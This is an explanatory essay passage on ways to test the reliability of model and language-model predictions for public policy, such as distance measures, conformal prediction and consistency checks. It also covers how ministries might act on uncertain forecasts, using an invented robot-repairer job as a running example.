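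One reason is that in high dimensions most of the space lies near the edge, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. Suppose every score runs from 0 to 1 and all combinations are equally likely. Each score then has a 90% chance of falling between 0.05 and 0.95. The share of cases with every score in that range is 81% with two scores, 35% with ten and about 0.0003% with 120, the number of ratings in the study with six invented jobs. With that many scores, almost every case is extreme on at least one, so other cases are unlikely to surround it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the hull test becomes useless when there are more inputs than known cases, as there were in that study.

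The number of inputs alone doesn't determine how many cases fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that 54% of ordinary test cases fell outside it in a credit dataset with 23 inputs, but only about 15% did in a set of over a million health records with the same number of inputs. The share was 52% in a census dataset used to predict income.

Their solution is to find the closest point on the hull and report how it differs from the case. One patient in the health records had a kidney function score of 5, where anything below 60 indicates disease. The closest point on the hull had a score of 88. A doctor seeing this would know that a prediction for the patient relied on people with much healthier kidneys. The ministry could use the same kind of report to see which of the robot repairer's skills made the job unusual.

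Another possible method is to measure distance inside a neural network. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) found that activity in the last internal layer of typical networks could be described with far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. In this smaller space, most test cases were inside the hull of the training data, but hull membership did not seem to be what mattered for good predictions. Because the network learns this space from past cases, it could discard the feature that makes an invented job different.

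### Mahalanobis distance and density

The Mahalanobis distance, which the ship study used, takes into account that some combinations of scores are rarer than others. For a case *x*, it is

√[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)],

where *μ* is the average of the known cases and *Σ* records how much each input varies and how the inputs move together. In the ministry's example, jobs that score high on programming tend to score low on repair. A job that scores high on both therefore counts as more unusual than one that scores high on either. The robot repairer's distance is about 3.2, while the farthest of the five known jobs is at 1.7.

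Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single cloud around their average. Suppose the ministry has 50 jobs close to (1,1) and 50 close to (5,5). A job at (3,3) would be unlike any of them, but its distance would be about zero because it is at the average, and it would probably be inside the hull too.

A density measure would detect this case because it estimates how many known cases are near a new one. The analyst has to choose how large a neighbourhood to search. With 120 ratings, nearly every small neighbourhood is empty, and one large enough to contain data may include jobs with little in common.

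The German research centre DFKI lists all three measures (Mahalanobis, Gower and density-based) in a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations that alter a model's inputs. DFKI warns that the choice of measure strongly affects the results. A ministry should therefore choose its measure and threshold before seeing which scenarios they would reject.

Even a well-chosen distance measure can miss a wrong response, as the Mahalanobis check largely did in the ship study. Planners also can't easily apply any of these measures to a language model's vast training text.

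### Comparing several models

Disagreement between models is easier to observe than distance, and it has exposed several of the problems described earlier, including the 3.6-fold gap in exposure scores and the AI climate models' growing differences over a warmer ocean. It can also reveal uncertainty that similar test scores hide. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared language models on two sets of difficult exam questions. Even the most accurate models gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions. The models had the same prompts and used settings that avoid random variation, so the disagreement reflected differences between the models.

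Yang and Wang then examined whether such differences change estimated effects. They used a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US schools, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. With these scores, the programme's estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44 standard deviations. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

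The range correctly shows that the size of the effect is uncertain. But all eight models gave estimates below the 0.44 obtained from human scores, so a planner who treated the range as the set of plausible values would have ruled out that figure. The human scores may contain errors too, but the models' agreement that the effect was below 0.4 does not prove that it was.

In a second re-analysis, Yang and Wang revisited a study that had found Russian state television was more likely to link officials to good economic news. They reproduced this finding using some models' labels for the news reports, but the direction reversed with other models' labels, and the results suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

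A simulation by Yang and Wang shows that more accurate labels can lead to a worse estimate. The true effect of a drug on the risk of a side effect is 1.0 on a statistical scale. One labeller is 85% accurate and makes random mistakes, which gives an estimate of 0.62. Two others are both about 94% accurate, but their estimates are further from 1.0. One mostly misses side effects in patients who took the drug, which gives 0.37, and the other mostly misses them in patients who did not, which gives 1.43.

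### Why models can agree on the same error

Suppose several models share an error with a standard deviation of 4 points because they learned from the same data, and each also has its own error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their predictions will typically differ by only about a point, but each will typically be wrong by about 4 points.

An ensemble of one model design has a similar weakness, even if its members learned from different samples. King and Zeng point out that researchers usually test convenient alternatives, such as the same type of equation with different variables. If every member of an ensemble assumes a straight-line relationship, none will show what happens if the true relationship is curved. King and Zeng's distance tests were meant to avoid this problem by giving a warning without requiring researchers to run every possible model.

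Rewording a prompt tests whether a single language model answers consistently. If equivalent wordings produce very different answers, at least one must be wrong. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as the models did in the test on published policy findings.

### Logical consistency between forecasts

The probabilities of logically related events must follow certain rules. For example, the chance that demand for robot repairers grows and the chance that it does not must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns such rules into tests that anyone can run before the outcome is known. It defines measures of inconsistency that are zero only when the forecasts obey the rule.

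One method is based on *arbitrage*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance when asked whether the economy will grow, and a 45% chance when asked whether it will not. A bettor could sell a ticket on each outcome, for €0.70 and €0.45, that pays €1 if that outcome occurs. The bettor collects €1.15 and pays out €1 in either case. The two forecasts add up to 15 points too much, so at least one must be off by 7.5 points or more.

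The same idea works for scenarios. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that the government will subsidise home robots, and that demand for repairers has a 90% chance of growing with the subsidy and a 50% chance without it. The overall chance of growth must be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. If the model gives 60% when asked directly, the ministry knows that at least one of the four figures is wrong, but not which.

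Consistent probabilities can still be uninformative or wrong. A model that gave every event and its opposite a 50% chance would pass the first test, whatever the events were. A model that gave growth a 95% chance and no growth a 5% chance would also pass, even if demand was almost certain to fall.

Consistent conditional forecasts also don't establish what a policy causes. A government might be more likely to subsidise robots when they are already selling well. Demand for repairers could then be higher in futures with the subsidy even if the subsidy had no effect. In that case, 90% and 50% could both be correct, but the difference between them would not be the effect of the subsidy.

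### Changing the hypothetical cause

To check a response, planners have to change the cause and compare the predictions. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend calculating the prediction before and after a specific change in one or more inputs. In one example, they add one room to a house and keep its other characteristics the same. The difference between the two predicted prices is the model's predicted effect of the extra room.

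Measuring how a model's prediction changes over a larger step in its inputs is more useful than measuring its slope at a single point, especially for a decision tree. A tree's slope is zero within each cell, even if the next cell has a very different prediction. With a larger step, we can cross into that cell and measure the difference.

A prediction that rises by 10 points and then falls by 10 shows no change between the start and the end, so Scholbeck and colleagues also measure how closely the prediction follows a straight line between the two points. They recommend reporting results separately for different groups, because an average can hide opposite effects. If a subsidy raises predicted employment by 4 points for young workers and lowers it by 4 points for an equal number of older ones, the average effect is zero. They also warn that a large change to the input can move it into a region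 with few training cases, where the model is unreliable.

The ministry can run a version of this test on a language model. Suppose the model predicts that a €1,000 wage subsidy will raise employment by 5 points. The ministry can then ask about no subsidy, a €1,000 charge on employers and a €10,000 subsidy. If the model predicts a 5-point increase every time, its prediction does not depend on the subsidy. The model may be responding only to being asked about a jobs policy.

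Tests like this revealed that the ship models didn't respond to speed and that the language models were erratic in predicting how climate messages affect action. The tests can't show whether a response is the right size, and they depend on knowing which direction is right. Someone who expected fines to make parents more punctual would have rejected a model that correctly predicted more late pickups at the Israeli daycare centres.

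### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to calculate a range that will contain the truth with a chosen frequency. It works with any model, even a badly designed one. Suppose the ministry wants 90% ranges for employment growth. It holds back 99 occupations when fitting its model, predicts the growth of each, and ranks the errors by absolute size. If the 90th smallest error is 6 percentage points, the range for each new occupation runs from 6 points below the prediction to 6 points above it.

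The guarantee follows from ranking the errors. If a new occupation comes from the same source as the 99 held-back ones, so that all 100 are interchangeable, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). There is a 90% chance that this error is among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the range contains the truth. A bad model has larger errors and therefore gets wider ranges, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time.

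This argument fails for an invented job because it does not come from the same source as the known ones. Its error could be larger than all 99 others and cannot be predicted from them. If the errors are normally distributed and typically three times as large for invented jobs, ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time will contain it only about 42% of the time. The ranges look the same for known and invented jobs, so a reader can't tell from the output that the guarantee no longer applies.

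The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a method can meet it while doing poorly on unusual occupations, which are the ones most like an invented job. Suppose 90% of the occupations are familiar and 10% are unusual. If the method's ranges contain the truth for 95% of the familiar occupations but only 45% of the unusual ones, it still reaches 90% overall.

A weighted version can correct for known differences between old and new cases. For instance, if the new cases include more technical jobs, it gives more weight to the errors for technical jobs. This requires some held-back cases that resemble the new ones. If there are none, the method can only return an unlimited range.

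Conformal ranges usually describe the level of an outcome. They don't directly cover a policy's treatment effect. Nobody can observe that effect for a single occupation, so there are no past errors to rank.

### The methods compared

The distance tests need only the inputs, so the ministry can run them before it asks a model anything. The other methods examine the model's answers or its past errors.

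| Method | What it needs | What it detects | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A model that gives percentages, and a calibration record on similar questions | Some of the answers most likely to be wrong | Confidence falls too little on hard questions |
| Convex hull test | The training inputs | Combinations of inputs outside the data | Holes inside the hull; flags nearly everything when there are many inputs |
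| Gower distance or density | The training inputs and a threshold | Cases with few similar ones in the data | Depends on the threshold; wrong responses near the data |
| Mahalanobis distance | The average, variation and correlations of the training inputs | Cases far from the average, including rare combinations | Gaps between clusters; wrong responses near the data |
| Several models or wordings | More than one answer to the same question | Answers that depend on the choice of model or wording | Errors that all the answers share |
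| Consistency checks | Forecasts that are logically linked | Sets of forecasts that cannot all be right | Forecasts that fit together but are wrong |
| Changing the cause | A model that can answer altered questions, and knowledge of the right direction | Missing or reversed responses | Responses of the wrong size; surprising effects |
| Conformal prediction | Held-back cases with known outcomes | Error ranges that are too narrow for familiar cases | New kinds of case; effects of policies |

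## Whether governments should act on such outputs

A prediction can pass every check a ministry can run and still be wrong, so officials have to decide how far to act on predictions they cannot verify. Some critics want governments to disregard them. Others would use them to explore possibilities, accept them under strict conditions, or combine them with real trials. Public bodies already publish and use such predictions, often saying little about how uncertain they are.

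### What public bodies report

*AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study for the UK government (Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio, 2026), projects that jobs directly involving AI will grow 34% a year, from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million in 2035, or about 12% of the workforce. The occupations that include these jobs would gain only about 1.1 million jobs over the period, so most of the increase must come from existing jobs that start to involve AI.

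Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio start from an older employment projection that does not cover recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. They assume that each industry adopts AI in line with AI's share of new patents in its field, with a five-year delay. They say there is no evidence yet on how long this delay is. Most AI technologies are at such an early stage that the patent data don't show where growth will level off. Where a fitted curve would have passed 100%, they replace it with a straight line.

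In the study's four scenarios, total employment in AI-related occupations grows by 8.2% to 12.4%. The 3.9 million figure comes from a single scenario and the five-year delay, so that range does not apply to it. The summary gives no error range for the figure. Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio call their method experimental and say they did not estimate how many jobs AI will displace. They still conclude that the country may need to train a significant part of its workforce in AI skills.

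The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) predicts how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. In 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal part of President Obama's health insurance law would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. Congress never passed the bill, so the prediction can't be checked. The economist Charles Manski notes in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) that the CBO described this estimate as uncertain but gave no range. He cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that an honest analyst could often report half or twice the published figure for a tax forecast. For the health bill, that would mean a range of about $170 billion to $670 billion.

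In a third case, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body under President Trump, used a language model to review contracts in the veterans' health system. *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes how they asked the model which contracts did not directly support patient care and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The list apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment. The model had only the wording of the contracts, which was little evidence of what would happen in a hospital without them. The employee who wrote the program later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

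### A university plans for an evacuation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a more careful process, in which the researchers worked with a university's emergency team for 16 months to develop a simulation. Five officials took part: two senior directors responsible for disaster recovery and the university's reputation, a social media director, and two emergency specialists.

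In the first version, 100 simulated students reacted online to an official lockdown message. The officials worried about misinformation in emergencies but doubted anyone could check the results, because much of the real conversation happens in private channels. So they and the researchers switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year in a stadium where staff can watch the crowd.

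The early versions of the simulation were useful partly because officials noticed what they got wrong. One official saw all the simulated people moving at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that graduates would look for their families. Nobody had mentioned family ties when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of those present were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed where graduates went to find them.

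The final version had nearly 13,000 simulated people. A language model, GPT-4.1, chose what each person did and wrote their messages, while fixed rules controlled walking and collisions. Three of the officials judged that the simulated crowd left an ordinary ceremony in about 20 minutes, much as the real one did. One said this match gave the team some basic trust in the simulation, and they went on to use it for storm and bomb-threat scenarios.

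The team measured how long 80% of the crowd took to get out. In the storm scenario, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut this time by 23%, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. An official suggested another exit behind the stage, but it did worse in the simulation and the team dropped it. The university adopted separate procedures for different kinds of emergency and new guidance for coordinators on directing crowds during a localised threat. The north-west exit went to a feasibility review, as building changes there normally do. The team had already used recordings of an earlier version to train coordinators for the 2025 ceremony.

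The officials had good reason to start with something they could check, but the check covered only the ordinary exit time. A simulation can reproduce a 20-minute exit and still be wrong about the effect of opening another gate, as the ship models were about speed. The university could test the 23% figure by opening the gate after an ordinary ceremony and timing the crowd. That would still not show how frightened people behave, which Li and colleagues acknowledge they had no chance to observe. They also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. Their evidence is that officials found the simulation useful, which does not show that it is accurate.

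Li and colleagues expect the approach to work best for recurring situations that officials can observe and control, such as hospital staffing at busy times. Neither long-term climate adaptation nor a job that nobody holds has a routine version to check first.

### Refusing to rely on the numbers

Manski calls exact predictions that rest on poorly supported assumptions *incredible certitude*. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019), he says such predictions are routine in policy analysis and statements of uncertainty are rare. He recommends starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reporting the range of answers they allow, and then showing how stronger assumptions narrow that range.

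Suppose 1,000 people took a training course and the ministry knows what happened to 600 of them, of whom 420 found work. If it assumes nothing about the other 400, the share who found work lies between 42% and 82%. If it assumes they found work at the same rate as the 600, the share is 70%. A minister who sees only the 70% cannot tell how much that figure depends on the assumption.

Manski finds little evidence for the general claim that the public cannot cope with uncertainty, which analysts often use to defend single figures. He notes that climate scientists regularly publish their uncertainty. He accepts that a single figure makes a decision simpler, but it can also make the decision worse. He proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high estimate for each bill. He objects to false precision, but would let a ministry use a model if it reported the results as an honest range.

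In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Normal Tech, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a dependable theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts, but they argue that neither exists for extinction caused by AI. They therefore regard the published probabilities as guesses. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3% and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%, and months of debate changed few minds.

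When forecasters disagree, their records on other questions do not settle who is right. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

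They also argue on political grounds that a government which imposes burdensome restrictions owes the people affected a justification they could reasonably accept. They still accept forecasts of AI milestones, and they favour policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

However, a government that rejects a forecast still acts on some view of the future. If the labour ministry dismisses its model's 90% and funds no training for robot repairers, it is acting as though demand will be too low to justify the cost. Nobody can test that assumption because the ministry hasn't written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if the evidence is so poor.

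The ministry needs a forecast, but that doesn't mean the model's is better than the officials' own guess. No one has compared the two for invented jobs. A more practical problem is that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't work that out from a single probability of extinction, even an accurate one.

A single probability also mixes evidence with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which three sides are visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the hidden sides. Someone who has to give one number might say 1/3, the share of stars on the visible sides. Lohn suggests reporting three numbers instead: the strength of the evidence for an outcome, the strength of the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. For the star,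 these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

A 90% chance of growth for robot repairers could correspond to 0.90 for growth, 0.10 against and 0 for ignorance, or to 0.009, 0.001 and 0.99. The evidence favours growth nine to one in both cases, but in the second there is hardly any evidence. A ministry might fund thousands of training places in the first case and commission research in the second. Somebody still has to estimate the ignorance, and an overconfident forecaster may put it too low.

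### Exploring without predicting

Steve Bankes argued in 1993 that analysts can learn from a model even if they don't trust its predictions, by running it under many assumptions and seeing what follows from each. Robust decision making develops this idea. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test a plan against many plausible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and change the plan to avoid them.

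Suppose the ministry plans 10,000 training places and tests the plan under 1,000 combinations of robot prices, breakdown rates and wages. The plan loses money in 300 of them, and in nearly all of those, robots are so cheap that owners replace them instead of repairing them. The ministry could fund 1,000 places now and add more only if new robots stay expensive. The 300 failures do not mean the plan has a 30% chance of losing money, because the analysts chose the combinations to cover the possibilities, regardless of how likely each one was.

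Running the same model with many different inputs cannot correct an error in the model itself. If a ship model wrongly predicts that slowing down saves no fuel, a speed limit will appear to lose money at every fuel price the analysts try. They would need to vary the model as well as its inputs.

A written scenario can expose weaknesses that a spreadsheet might miss. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project challenges people who propose policies for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the policy helps. In one of its examples, a writer who proposes retraining programmes and imagines AI doing all office work has to say where the workers go next, whether there are enough manual jobs for them, and how soon robots will take those too. Without these details, retraining can look like an obvious answer to AI, because workers who lost their jobs to earlier technologies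 often moved into new kinds of work.

The group applied the test to its own plans. In its draft story, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the technology to verify such an agreement did not exist yet. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what it thought governments should do now.

Readers, and sometimes writers, may mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the story has an 11% chance of coming true, even though every step looks likely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine, and that writing a detailed story can make the writer more confident without making them less confused. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies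 that work in many of them. This helps a ministry choose policies, but not decide how much to spend on each.

### Setting conditions

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for governments to use simulated populations. First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because the historical records behind them may reflect discrimination. Second, the people a simulation represents should help design, check and interpret it. Third, an identifiable person should be accountable for each important choice, with independent validation and a way for those affected to challenge the result.

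They also want developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, how they tested it, who should interpret it, and where it has succeeded or failed in use. For the robot repairers, a report could show that the ministry's staff invented the job's skill scores and that the model had never predicted demand for a new occupation. Such details would be less likely to get lost if they appeared alongside the 90% figure. Luo and colleagues warn that once a flawed figure enters the official record, later analysts may treat it as an established baseline.

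These conditions do more to prevent abuse than to establish accuracy. An independent reviewer would have no outcomes to compare with the predictions, a problem that Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Accurate simulations can also be dangerous, since a model of a crowd could help an attacker as well as an emergency planner. Consultation and review take time and money that a small agency may not have.

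A US court can strike down a federal rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. Coglianese asked ChatGPT about the national limit for ozone in the air and got a recommendation to lower it from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He argues that the Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully adopt the lower limit based on that recommendation alone. It would have to examine the health evidence and compare the alternatives, much as it does now.

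He does not think the law forbids relying on a model. If an agency can show that a tool outperforms people at a repeated task, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be unlawful. Tools have no such track record on one-off policy questions. This legal test is a strong safeguard for regulations, but a court may never review an employment projection that only influences how many training places a ministry funds.

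Yin proposes in IZA World of Labor that researchers publish the range of exposure scores across different measures, and that governments stop basing retraining priorities on one model's estimate. This would be an easy improvement, but governments would still have to choose a policy when the estimates conflict.

### Correcting a simulation with a real trial

If a ministry can try a policy on a small scale, it can measure the simulation's error and subtract it. Suppose a simulation of everyone who might receive a letter about retraining predicts that it will raise their willingness to retrain by 12 points on a 100-point scale. The ministry then recruits 500 of these people at random and sends the letter to half of them. The measured effect is 6 points, but the simulation predicts 13 for the same 500 people, so it overstates the effect by 7. The corrected estimate is

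12 − (13 − 6) = 5 points.

The method works even if the simulation is badly biased, because a random sample should show the same average bias as the whole group. If the simulated effect for the whole group has a standard error of 0.5 points and the correction has a standard error of 2 points, the combined standard error is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.1 points. The 95% range runs from about 1 to 9 points. Simulating more people would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the trial.

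The simulation therefore adds less than its size suggests. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial alone would give an estimate of 6 points with a standard error of 2.2. Adding the simulation improves precision only if it predicts some of the differences between people. If it doesn't, simply subtracting its predictions can make the estimate less precise.

*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that limits this risk. The method combines an estimate from the trial alone with estimates that also use various models' predictions, weighted to give the most precise result. In large samples, it is provably at least as precise as the standard method, however biased the models are. In tests on several past experiments, each cut to 75 participants, it matched the standard method's precision with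 up to 20% fewer people.

Ruan, Ma and colleagues (*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, 2025) let the weight on a model's predictions vary between groups of people, since a model may predict some groups better than others. They use the model mainly to extract information from material that standard methods often leave out, such as written survey answers. Van Loon and Kanopka (*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, 2026) derive estimates that remain unbiased in small samples too. They consider simulated respondents an unreliable replacement for people, but see value in using the predictions alongside real answers.

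This is the best-supported way to use a simulation for policy, because its guarantees hold even if the model is wrong. But it requires a trial, which can measure only some of a policy's effects. If 500 people train as repairers, most may find work, but 50,000 may compete for the same jobs and push down wages. Manski (2026), in *Acceptance speech*, encourages policy experiments where they are feasible but calls them "far from a panacea". For robot repairers, the ministry could test how well people learn the skills, but not demand for a service that does not exist yet.

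### When two models favour opposite policies

Suppose two models fit past training programmes equally well, but for a proposed programme, model A predicts a net benefit of €10,000 per training place and model B predicts a net loss of €6,000. The ministry can fund up to 10,000 places. It could first run a €5 million pilot that would show which model is right, but the delay would reduce later gains or losses by a tenth.

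A planner's *regret* is the difference between an option's result and the best result available under the same model. Funding nothing gives up €100 million if A is right, and funding every place loses €60 million if B is right. The table gives results in millions of euros.

| Option | If A is right | If B is right | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all 10,000 places | +100 | −60 | +20 | 60 |
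| Fund 6,250 places | +62.5 | −37.5 | +12.5 | 37.5 |
| Fund none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Run the pilot, then decide | +85 | −5 | +40 | 15 |

Without the pilot, a ministry that goes by the average would fund every place. That average gives both models equal weight, and the data provide no reason for this. If the ministry thought A had less than a 37.5% chance of being right, funding nothing would have the better average.

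*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio) proposes choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, without assigning weights to the models. Under this rule, the ministry would fund 6,250 places, the number at which its regret is the same whichever model is right. But the result depends on which models the analysts include. Adding a third model that predicted a loss of €20,000 per place would reduce the number to about 3,300, even if hardly anyone believed it.

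The pilot does best by both rules, but if it identified the right model only 72% of the time, its average would be no better than that of funding every place at once. A pilot that took several years could also forgo far more benefits than the one in the table.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

The ministry might do better still by starting the full programme and stopping it after a year if it fails. If that limited the loss under model B to €12 million, the average would be €44 million and the largest regret €12 million, both better than with the pilot. The ministry could then act on a fairly unreliable prediction without risking much, provided it recognised the failure in time and was willing to close a programme it had announced.

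A choice can be reversible for a government but not for the people affected. The ministry can close a course at the end of the year, but trainees cannot get back the year they spent preparing for jobs that never appeared. A hospital can reinstate a cancelled safety contract, but that doesn't undo an injury that happened in the meantime. These losses belong in the table, and they justify asking for stronger evidence before acting.

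Waiting can be irreversible too. If it takes three years to train a repairer, a ministry that waits for proof of demand will get its repairers three years late. The dispute over extinction risk is hard to settle partly because neither side can run a pilot. People who fear extinction see delay as the mistake that nobody can correct, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI could increase the danger.

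When the timing is uncertain, a government can tie its decision to an observable event instead of a forecast date. The AI Futures Project's dates for advanced AI moved by more than a year within 2026, so a policy based on one of them would have needed rewriting. The labour ministry could design the course and recruit teachers now, then open places once 5% of households own a robot that needs repairs. It would still need to choose the threshold sensibly, but it could observe when households reached it.
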